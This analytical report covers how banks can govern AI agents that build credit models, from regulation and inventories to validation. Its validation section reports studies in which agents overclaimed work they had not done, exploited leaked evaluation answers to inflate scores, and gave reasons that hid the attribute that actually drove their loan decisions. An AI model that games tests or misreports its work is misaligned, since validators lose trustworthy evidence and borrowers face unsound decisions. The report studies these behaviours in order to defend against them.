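Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its model-risk principles, SS1/23, since 17 May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. This would leave out many small card lenders. The PRA accepts qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so a system that gives yes-or-no answers can still be in scope. It also tells banks to consider model-risk controls for complex rules that materially affect business decisions, even if the rules are not models. This largely solves the problem of the three-accounts rule, although a bank could still argue that one line of code is not complex.

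Canada's guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and also covers methods that rest on judgement, so even the policy on missed payments might count as a model.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents, with a twelve-month transition period after the final version. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The guidelines concern AI rather than models, so an ordinary if-then rule probably falls outside them.

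The EU's AI Act is the only statute among these texts. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls it "hard law", in contrast to "soft law" in the United States. The Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. A bank that builds such a high-risk system for its own use takes on the duties of a provider, including technical documentation and an entry in an EU database. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. For credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027.

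The Act's definition of AI, as explained in its recitals, excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. That exclusion clearly covers the missed-payments policy, but it may not cover a rule that an agent wrote, since no person defined it. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission also placed some uses of logistic regression outside the definition, which gives banks room to argue that a traditional scorecard is not AI.

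The table gives one reading of how each text would treat the four products.

| Text | Key date | Scorecard | Missed-payments rule | Three-accounts rule | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Issued 17 April 2026 | In | Out | Unclear | Out |
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since 17 May 2024 | In | Out, though controls may apply | Probably in | Probably in |
| Canada, E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | In | Arguably in | In | In |
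| Singapore, draft AI guidelines | Published November 2025 | In if it counts as AI | Probably out | Unclear | In |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Disputed | Out | Unclear | In |

SR 26-2 is the only text in the table that excludes the prompt.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's November 2026 framework addresses agents at US national banks, although the OCC wrote it for examiners. When a bank classifies a use of AI, it might weigh the possible consequences, the AI's power to act, which the OCC calls "transfer of agency", and the degree of human oversight.

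The OCC groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Morrison Foerster's summary gives enough detail to apply them to the card lender.

Before deployment, the lender might write down what its builder agent may and may not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to step in. The lender would rate the risk by considering the consequences of a wrong decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the agent's autonomy and permissions, and the systems that depend on the agent. Controls could include a person who approves each deployment ("human in the loop") or one who watches and can intervene in practice ("human on the loop"). For oversight, the lender would name an accountable executive, keep a complete inventory, and give someone authority to approve or refuse at important stages. Resilience means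 being able to detect a failure, suspend the agent and keep lending without it. Assurance is the evidence from testing and audit that all this works.

In a footnote, the OCC explains that MRM principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is meant more for generative or agentic AI. Morrison Foerster's summary says some of the principles may still be useful for agents. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same answer to the same input, and how much it relies on models that an outside company keeps updating.

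Under this approach, an examiner could review the three-accounts rule by examining the agent that wrote and deployed it. The rule may not be a model, but the agent can change who gets credit, which is a serious consequence.

The lender may not be required to do any of this. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Nearly every suggestion in the framework is worded with "may" or "could". The framework may still influence banks in practice, because they typically follow such guidance closely even though it does not bind them, as Schroeder reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

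State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published its own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Many of these banks are far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, so the playbook could reach lenders for whom the federal guidance has little relevance. By November, state agencies were making AI part of routine supervision for both banks and nonbank lenders, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

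The federal agencies may still change what counts as a model. In April, the OCC (2026) promised a request for information in "the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), a notice from 13 November, concerns a separate consultation. That consultation matters to banks that rent an agent from an outside company, but it will not settle the definition of a model.

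### Where should agents belong?

Some people want banks to extend the MRM they already have. Meghji, formerly the FDIC's chief innovation officer, advises banks to put their high-risk AI through existing validation, monitoring and change procedures, and to document where those procedures fit poorly and what the bank does instead. Meghji thinks setting up a new committee and policy for AI would be a mistake. The newsletter *The Diligence Wall* makes the case using the example of an agent that the technology company FIS sells for fighting financial crime. The agent compares activity with known patterns and picks out the riskiest cases, and calling it an agent does not change the fact that banks have validated models for this job for over a decade. The newsletter predicts that banks that rely on the exclusion will have to redo their work when the agencies end it.

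Other interested parties take a similar view, in less detail. Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House that the existing federal framework could accommodate AI, but that banks and examiners needed a clear, shared understanding of what regulators expect.

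The case for treating agents separately starts from the claim that they change too often to be validated. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion piece, calls validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors update continuously and staff put to unforeseen uses. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the Fed's reasons for the exclusion, saying that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that novel technologies "may require a different approach". She said other kinds of risk management should support the use of agents, but she did not propose a new rulebook. An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) goes further and recommends that supervisors focus more on outcomes than on processes.

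On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released a separate framework for AI in financial services, which more than 100 financial institutions helped develop. It contains 230 control objectives, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

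The objection about constant change is a good argument against validating an agent once and trusting the result, but a much weaker one against validating what the agent builds. A scorecard with fixed weights gives the same answers next month even if a vendor replaces the base model, the general-purpose language model on which the agent runs. The card lender could already put its scorecards through ordinary MRM. But if it governed models under MRM and agents under a separate AI framework, the three-accounts rule might not be covered by either.

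If systems are classified by consequence alone, a scorecard and a rule that refuse the same people get the same attention, and nobody gains by rewriting one as the other. The OCC has favoured this approach since at least 2021, when it told examiners in a handbook that risk management should match the risk of the function that the AI supports, whether or not the AI is a model (quoted in RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Management Checklist*, 2026). The agency withdrew the handbook in April 2026 along with its older MRM guidance, but the framework it issued that November is built on much the same idea.

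A consequence test has to turn into a rating at some point, and *Recursive Governance* contains a worked formula:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

I is the potential harm of a wrong output, scored from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, scored from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total of the points for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that takes an irreversible action, such as a credit decision, adds 5. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

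The card lender's agent can read account data and change live credit decisions without review. It gets 10 for harm, 5 for autonomy and 5.5 for tools, so R is 32.2 and the agent is in the top tier. If a person had to approve each deployment, the agent would count as making recommendations to a human decision-maker, which the paper's scale gives 5 for harm and 1 for autonomy. R would drop to 5.2, in the lowest tier, which requires only basic checks on the agent's output. But if that person approves four systems every working day without reading them, the agent has as much autonomy as before, and its rating is two tiers too low.

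Narayanan and Nagaraj are also wrong to claim that a large number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Under their own scoring, an agent with 10 for harm, 4 for autonomy and no tools scores 24, in the middle tier, and adding 60 read-only tools would raise its score to 32, in a higher tier. This error makes a bank too cautious, so it matters less than the one about approvals.

Consequences are a sensible basis for deciding which systems enter the inventory and how much review they get. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, and MRM has methods for this, developed over decades of work with scorecards, that an AI framework would have to reinvent. One workable arrangement is therefore to register any system that can change what happens to a customer, apply MRM methods to that system, and govern the agent that built it mainly through its permissions. The main weakness is that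 the bank must judge consequences before they occur, and a rule that affects a few hundred applicants this month may affect many more after the next marketing campaign.

### What an entry should contain

Under SR 26-2, an inventory should hold enough information to understand risk both for each model and in aggregate. The entry for an agent-built system needs the usual details of purpose, owner and validation, plus details that a human team could have supplied from memory, such as the reason for choosing a threshold of three. The agent that chose the threshold may have no memory of the session, and a later version may invent a plausible reason when a validator asks.

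| Field | Example for the three-accounts rule | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Builder version | The agent's release number and the exact base model | To find everything that a faulty release built |
| Prompt | The manager's request, the agent's standing instructions and a log of every threshold it tried | To tell a searched threshold from a guess |
| Data | Accounts opened from January 2023 to June 2025, with a fingerprint of the table | To find every system that used bad data |
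| Parent model | The previous version of the rule, and any scorecard whose output it uses | To see which faults it may have inherited |
| Permissions | May decline applications for the standard card, and nothing else | To stop anyone reusing it elsewhere |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it | To remove rules that nobody looks after |

Software should fill in most of these fields from logs. If the builder agent writes its own entry, a mistake about which data it used will appear in both the rule and the record. People should write the purpose and rate the materiality, because the agent follows its team's instructions, and a team under pressure to deploy benefits from a low rating.

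The owner should be a person who can answer for the system. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks who is accountable when an agent's decisions have a disparate impact, falling more heavily on a protected group, and whether the bank can say whose name belongs on the examination finding. SR 11-7 assumed that every model had such a person. When an agent builds the system, the manager who typed the request may not know that it produced a decline rule, and the engineers who maintain the agent may never have heard of the product.

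### The register as a graph

An ordinary inventory is a list, which makes it hard to see how one fault spreads. Suppose the card lender discovers that a month of defaults is missing from the table of past accounts the agent used to fit a scorecard. A formula for credit limits takes the scorecard's PD as an input, and a decline rule applies only to people who score between 550 and 570. Neither the formula nor the rule used the table directly, so a search of the list for that table would find only the scorecard.

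*Recursive Governance* proposes storing the inventory as a graph instead, with an arrow from each item to whatever uses it, so the bank can trace a faulty item to everything that depends on it. In the paper, software does this automatically. If an agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others, and leaves the rest running. The authors simulated 17 agents. When one failed, the six that depended on it stopped and the other ten carried on. The blocking rule guarantees that result, so the simulation shows that the method works as designed but not whether a bank would want it.

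A card lender probably would not want all of it. Blocking a live fraud rule leaves the lender with no fraud rule, which could cost more than a slightly wrong one, so each entry needs a fallback such as the previous version. The arrows also mean different things. Corrupt input data makes a scorecard wrong immediately, but if the builder agent fails a test in December, the scorecard it wrote in March may still be good and only needs to be rechecked.

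Credit models also form loops. A lender sees repayment only from applicants it approves, so this year's scorecard affects the data used to build next year's. The paper treats each round of a loop as a separate item, which suits scorecards because each version already has a date.

A harder problem is that the graph contains only the connections somebody has declared or software has detected. Two scorecards may depend on the same credit bureau's records under different table names, and the graph will show them as unrelated.

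### A gate that blocks what is not registered

Banks have traditionally relied on staff to register models, but an agent can deploy a system before anyone knows it exists. *Recursive Governance* describes a technical gate in which software scans the agents' configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone changes them. The software records each agent's base model, tools, instructions and declared dependencies. An agent without "validated" status in the inventory cannot run outside development, even if somebody has installed it.

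The card lender could put the same kind of gate in front of what its agent builds. The agent submits each finished rule to the register and has no credentials for the live decision system. The register checks the required fields against the logs and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any character in the file. Before loading a rule, the decision system recomputes the hash and looks it up in the register. It does not load the rule if there is no match or the entry has expired. The hash has to cover settings as well as code, or someone could change a threshold after approval, much as happened at Two Sigma.

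The lender then has to choose what the gate checks. If the gate requires a full validation, it will stop 880 of the 1,000 systems that the agent can build in a year. If it requires only a completed entry, it will let all 1,000 through, because agents fill in forms very well. SR 26-2 allows a middle course, in which a bank can use a model before validation if the need is urgent and the bank adds limits. The register could record such a system as provisional, and the decision system could apply it to a small share of applicants until a validator has reviewed it.

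A gate can't catch changes that bypass it. A marketing team can filter out applicants in a spreadsheet before they reach the decision system. The agent may also have a login to an outside company's fraud software that lets it add rules through that company's website. The lender can look for such gaps by sampling yesterday's refusals and tracing each to a registered system. A refusal it cannot trace suggests that something is missing from the register.

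### Can a complete register still be useless?

JPMorgan knew about its VaR model and Silicon Valley Bank about its deposit assumption, so listing them in a perfect inventory would not have prevented either failure. A bank could meet every requirement above and still have thousands of accurate entries that nobody reads.

Narayanan and Nagaraj make a related criticism of their own profession, arguing that adding fields to a traditional inventory will not help, because a periodic record describes what a system is, while the risk from an agent depends on what it is doing now and what it connects to. This is convincing for agents, since a vendor can replace the base model between two reviews. It applies less to a frozen scorecard, because the inventory can describe its formula completely and correctly for as long as the scorecard is live. How the scorecard is used does change, though, and a static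 entry will not record that.

Some entries are also uninformative from the start. A language model can write any number of sentences like "Improves risk-adjusted outcomes for new customers", which is true of almost any credit rule. A better entry commits the builder to specific claims that could prove false, such as that the rule applies to the standard card and will decline about 2% of applicants. Software can compare that forecast with the actual rate every week and alert the owner if the rule declines 6%, so the entry is useful even if nobody opens it. The bank can also run drills that time how long staff take to list every live system that used a particular table and to switch one off.

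Such checks catch a rule that behaves differently from what the agent expected, but not a mistake the agent made in forming that expectation. If it mistook credit checks for opened accounts when it tested the three-accounts rule on past applicants, its forecast of 2% contains the same mistake. The live rule will then decline 2% of applicants, as registered, but many of them will be the wrong people. To find that error, someone has to examine what the rule measures and why anyone thought it would predict default.

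## Reviewing the design of a model that no person designed

A review of conceptual soundness can expose a fault like the one in the three-accounts rule because the reviewer starts with what each input means. The reviewer asks where the number came from, when the bank learned it, and why it should still predict default after the customers or the economy change.

### What a test score leaves out

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working model that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The instructions described one of its eight inputs as the scheduled departure time, but the data held the actual departure time, which nobody knows in advance. The comparison between agents was still fair because they all had the same data. However, an airline that used one of the models for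 real forecasts would find it less accurate than it was in testing. A test on a million held-out flights would not have revealed the problem, because their records also contained the actual departure time. A card lender could make this mistake with a field such as "calls from the collections team", which is always empty for a new applicant.

A test score also doesn't show whether an input causes default or is merely correlated with it. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have default rates of 10% and 5%. A certain mobile network serves 80% of the riskier group and 20% of the safer group, but using it makes no difference to repayment within either group. Overall, the network's customers default at a rate of 9% and everyone else at 6%. An agent that searches for predictive inputs will choose the network, which will also predict default in the holdout data.

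If the two groups differ by race, the lender is now using race without having recorded it. If the groups answered different advertisements, the input is probably lawful, but its usefulness is accidental and will end when the advertising changes.

### Asking an agent for its reasons

A validator who reviews a colleague's scorecard spends much of the time asking questions, such as why it has three bins, what the developer tried before, and why they dropped it. Some of the answers may exist only in the developer's memory. Developers misremember and justify themselves afterwards, but they usually know what they did.

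An agent answers questions about its design choices fluently. The validator has to establish whether the agent did the work it describes and whether it made those choices for the reasons it gives.

Agents' reports are poor evidence of the work they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared the final reports with logs of what the agents had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one requested file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. The jobs involved reading rather than modelling, but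 they were feasible, and each model could process all the files at once.

Figures for research work look as bad but are less certain. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the inspected cases, but adds that such evidence comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge.

A validator can mostly trust an agent's admission of failure, but should look for proof when the agent claims success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Challenging the agent sometimes helps too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) draws its cases from sessions in which a user disputed a claim and the agent then conceded that it was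 wrong or unsupported.

Proof of what an agent did has to come from the log of actions it carried out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes this log from the agent's plan and report, which the agent writes. If the agent reports a test on accounts from 2024, the log should contain the command that ran it.

A log records actions but not the reasons for them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 tested this by adding hints to questions, and that the models often followed a hint without mentioning it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, in which a mistake is inserted into the written reasoning.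 If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step.

Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, and some researchers find that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. An agent may well need to write out its working to compare default rates at ten thresholds, but it can prefer an input because the column has a familiar name without writing anything.

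*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to lending. Seven language models approved or rejected synthetic loan applications, which were paired so that the two differed in one attribute. An attribute counted as an unstated bias if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped pairs. In one pair, it rejected an applicant because of their debt-to-income ratio, then approved one with the same finances but a different religion, explaining that good credit outweighed the ratio.

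The agent's explanation of its design matters most for a prompt that approves or declines applicants, because the bank has little else to review. A scorecard is easier to review because the validator can read its weights and needs the explanation only for the choices behind them.

Arcuschin and colleagues' method can also partly replace the interview. If the bank has kept the prompt, the data and the agent's version, a validator can rerun the project from the start with one column renamed and see whether the scorecard changes, which is impossible with a human developer. One rerun is not enough, because a change in the scorecard may be due to chance rather than to the renamed column. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated identical runs 52 times, the results from a single combination of agent and model typically varied more than the averages of the six combinations they compared.

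### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

Lenders often measure a scorecard by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the scorecard ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good payer. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose an agent builds N scorecards that are all equally good, with a true AUC of 0.75, and tests them on 16,000 held-out accounts that include 800 defaults. By Hanley and McNeil's standard formula, a measured AUC on a sample of this size has a standard error of about 0.01. Each result is the truth plus an error:

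$$\text{measured}_i = 0.75 + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.01^2)$$

For any one scorecard, the error is as likely to be negative as positive. But the agent keeps the scorecard with the highest result, so it keeps the one with the luckiest error. The expected overstatement is

$$E\left[\max_i e_i\right] = 0.01 \times m_N$$

where m is the average size of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The agent will therefore report an AUC of about 0.765 after 10 candidates and 0.782 after 1,000, for a scorecard worth 0.75.

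That calculation assumes independent errors, which is too pessimistic. An agent tests its candidates on the same accounts, and many candidates share inputs, so their errors tend to be correlated. An error common to all candidates does not affect which one scores highest. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overstatement is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

| Candidates tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
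|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

The winning scorecard is no worse than the others, but people make harmful decisions based on its inflated AUC. For example, if the lender's current scorecard has a true AUC of 0.76, the lender will replace it with a new one whose measured AUC is 0.782 but whose true AUC is only 0.75.

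Real candidates differ in quality, so searching does find better ones. If their true AUCs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as that of the measurement error, the best of 1,000 independent candidates will score about 0.046 above the average, and half of that gain will be true improvement.

A validator has to know how large the search was to correct for it. The validator learns almost nothing from a shortlist of five if the agent drew it from 2,000 candidates. The log should include candidates that the agent dropped after a glance at the score, and every setting that a tuning program tried within a single experiment.

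Investors have the same problem with trading strategies, which they often judge by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by volatility. Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) measures how confident an investor can be that a strategy beats the level that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck. They approximate that level as

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N e}\right)\right]$$

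where V is the variance of the ratios across the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. The full test also allows for a short track record and for skewed or extreme returns. With 0.01 in place of √V, the formula gives 0.016 for 10 candidates and 0.033 for 1,000, so a validator could use it to set the margin by which a new scorecard must beat the old one. N should be the number of effectively independent attempts, and estimating that takes judgement.

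A larger sample also reduces selection error. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents tuned their models on 100,000 flights, and choosing the winner on those flights worked almost as well as choosing it on the million hidden ones. But both sets of flights came from 2006, and on flights from 2007 the agents' average improvement over the starting model fell from 0.028 to 0.009. The researchers did not test why. A lender that wants to know how well a scorecard will perform next year should therefore hold back accounts from a later period as well as a random sample.

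### How builder agents get hold of the answers

Selection error affects even agents that follow every rule. A score can also be too high because of leakage, when the test answers get into the model during development.

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 34 modelling tasks. The agents' files included an evaluation set with the correct answers. A simulated user, who saw only the score on that set, demanded improvement for up to 30 rounds. In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), the agent exploited the answers, mostly by copying them or training on them. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 instead of 403.) Better-performing agents exploited the answers more often.

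*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) hid the leak in the data. In one of its three artificial tasks, records from the same source, such as one customer, appear in both the training and the test data, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. A lender whose customers hold several accounts would create this leak by splitting accounts at random between training and test data. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on that task, and AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs as exploiting the metric. The judges also counted solutions that came from ordinary tuning and then failed on new data, so the 57.1% figure does not measure dishonesty. Still, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in most of the runs where they used it.

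Telling agents not to cheat worked far better in one experiment than in the other. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, which had only 12 runs per setting, an explicit ban on using the evaluation answers cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. In Prasad and colleagues' much larger experiment, a warning against leakage and similar shortcuts cut it from 60.2% to 54.0%. The most likely explanation is that the ban named a specific act, while agents given the warning had to recognise a flaw in the data and give up the points they could gain from it.

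Exploitation rates also depend on the software that organises an agent's work. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) found exploitation in up to 47.9% of runs with one such program and in none with another, but did not estimate how often its checks were wrong. A lender therefore cannot rely on a published rate and would have to measure its own.

Even a low rate of rule-breaking can be dangerous when a bank keeps the best of many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put no pressure on their agents, and only 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.770.

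Five of the ten had trained on the evaluation file. Their models predicted the hidden flights better, probably because they had learned from more recent data, but a bank that allowed this would no longer have an untouched evaluation file. The other five calculated inputs from the whole batch of flights they were scoring. In lending, that would make an applicant's score depend on who else applied that day. A validator can detect this without reading any code, by scoring the same applicant in two different batches.

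### Keeping the answers out of reach

Access controls are more reliable than instructions. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on three modelling tasks, including a credit-risk model. The attacker could rewrite the scoring code or train on the test data. Locking only the code or only the data left the other open to attack, but locking both stopped every attack. The study's language models were small and weak, so its results are better evidence about the locks than about how often today's agents would try to get around them.

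Keeping agents from scoring their own work can even lead to better models. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 80% of the labelled data for training. Software outside the agents' control scored their candidate models on another 10% and used the last 10% to choose the winner. After 24 hours, this system placed 13 percentile points higher on contest leaderboards than a version in which agents scored their own work. Most of the benefit seems to have come from consistent scoring, because it made little difference which of the two hidden portions was used to choose the winner.

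Scores still reveal a little about hidden data, so an agent that sees the scores of 1,000 candidates can gradually fit its choices to accounts it has never seen. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout (2015) limits this overfitting. Software compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the agent gets only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it gets the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

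Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents even less, only a yes or no to whether a candidate beat the best so far. The winning model can then depend on the holdout only through a short string of answers. Since there are few such strings, there are few models that the search could have produced, and this limits how lucky the winner can be:

$$|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

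Here n is the number of held-out cases, N is the number of possible yes-or-no histories up to the j-th improvement, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 5,000 cases and at most 50 attempts, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The limit applies to measures such as accuracy (the share of cases a model gets right) and would need adapting for AUC. On all eight datasets in the study, agents with yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

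The validator should also keep one set of accounts that no agent has ever queried, and test the finished scorecard on it once. This makes testing less precise for a small lender. If it splits its 800 held-out defaults between the agent and the validator, the standard error of each test rises from 0.010 to 0.014.

### What a reviewer can still check

Before the agent begins, a bank can make the design easier to review by restricting the agent to models that people can read, such as scorecards with at most a dozen inputs. It can also impose monotonic constraints, which fix the direction of an input's effect. A constraint that the score must never rise with utilisation would rule out the version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's scorecard with the wrong sign, without any data on defaults. It would not rule out a weight with the right sign but the wrong size. Some real relationships change direction, so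 a person has to choose which inputs to constrain.

Replication tests whether a model did well because of its method or by chance. Bertran and colleagues had one agent summarise its method, then gave the summary and the training data to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation data. With summaries of at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, the fresh agent came close to the original result or beat it at 38 of 41 points in the search. The researchers then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. Replication from a somewhat longer summary failed at all 38 points where the original had badly overfitted, and also at 6 of the 64 where it had not.

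For a bank, the replication should start from raw records. If the second agent starts from the first agent's cleaned table, it will inherit errors such as credit checks counted as opened accounts. Even when it starts from raw records, the second agent may misread them in the same way as the first, particularly if both run on the same base model.

The validator can compare the result with a benchmark model, such as a plain logistic regression on the same accounts. If a complicated model barely beats the benchmark, the bank can use the simple one. A very large improvement is a reason to look for a leak, but score comparisons are only a rough guide. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered flagging any run whose best evaluation score exceeded its hidden score by more than 0.03. That rule would have thrown out two legitimate runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation answers. They relied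 instead on tracing where the answers went in the code, and read every suspicious case themselves.

Proxy discrimination needs its own tests. Changing an applicant's stated religion, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, can expose bias in a prompt that includes the whole application. This test doesn't work on a scorecard with no field for religion, because the score cannot change. The validator has to check instead whether an input still predicts default within each group of people. The mobile network fails this check because, within the riskier group, its customers and everyone else default at the same 10% rate.

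Most real inputs predict default within groups but are also more common in one group, so the lender has to look for an alternative that predicts about as well and leaves a smaller gap between groups. Agents are well suited to that search, although the smallest gap among hundreds of candidates will be partly due to luck, as will the highest AUC. US card lenders generally do not record applicants' race and have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds more error.

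### Could tests replace the review?

There is a reasonable case for relying on tests instead of looking for the reasons behind a model's design. Theory never ruled out many inputs in credit scoring, since people can think of a reason to include almost any of them. A language model can now write equally persuasive explanations of why frequent address changes raise the risk of default and why they lower it. A good rationale used to show at least that somebody had thought about the problem, but it is weaker evidence when it takes no effort to produce. Tests remain useful because a model can still fail them.

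SR 26-2 gives this view some support. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating theory. Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. For a large model with hundreds of inputs, they may be the only practical way to see what drives its decisions.

However, SR 26-2 lists these measures as ways to assess conceptual soundness, and still expects banks to assess the model's assumptions and choice of data. That assessment is worth keeping because the measures can miss problems with the data. An interpretability measure would correctly show that departure time matters a lot to the flight model, and a benchmark model with the same field would benefit from the same mistake. Tests would also miss the problems with the credit checks and the mobile network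 unless someone had designed them to catch those problems. To design such a test, someone must first suspect the problem, which requires knowing what the data means and how lending works.

Tests can handle much of the rest of the review. If a scorecard uses only familiar inputs with fixed directions, software can check its arithmetic, replicate it and compare it with a benchmark, and a person adds little by rereading the formula. The questions about meaning, timing and stand-ins mostly concern inputs rather than scorecards. A bank could therefore have people review each input once and approve it for stated uses, then let the agent combine approved inputs. An input that the agent invents, such as the ratio of two fields, would need its own review.

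The weak point of this arrangement is combinations of inputs. Postcode, employer and mobile network may each reveal little about race but together reveal a lot, so the bank would have to repeat the proxy tests on every finished scorecard. It would also have to judge how each input will behave in conditions its data does not cover, which it can check only once the scorecard is in use.

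## Monitoring outcomes, and how long an error can go unseen

A bank needs to monitor outcomes because a design review can't establish how a scorecard will behave with next year's customers. This monitoring covers three activities that work at very different speeds. In back-testing, the bank compares the defaults a model predicted with the ones that happened, so it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. In drift monitoring, it compares today's applicants with those in the development data, which it can do without waiting. In harm monitoring, it checks its decisions for harm, for example by tracking how many applicants it refuses and who they are.

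### How many loans does a back-test need?

Suppose a scorecard predicts that 2% of new accounts will default within twelve months, but the true rate is 3%. The lender will have half as many defaults again as it planned for. It wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the forecast is right (a one-sided 5% test) and catches this error 80% of the time (80% power). The number of accounts it needs is

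$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.140 + 0.842\times 0.171}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400$$

where p₀ is the predicted rate, p₁ is the true rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Among 1,400 accounts, the lender should see about 28 defaults if the scorecard is right and 42 if it is wrong. The alarm goes off at around 37.

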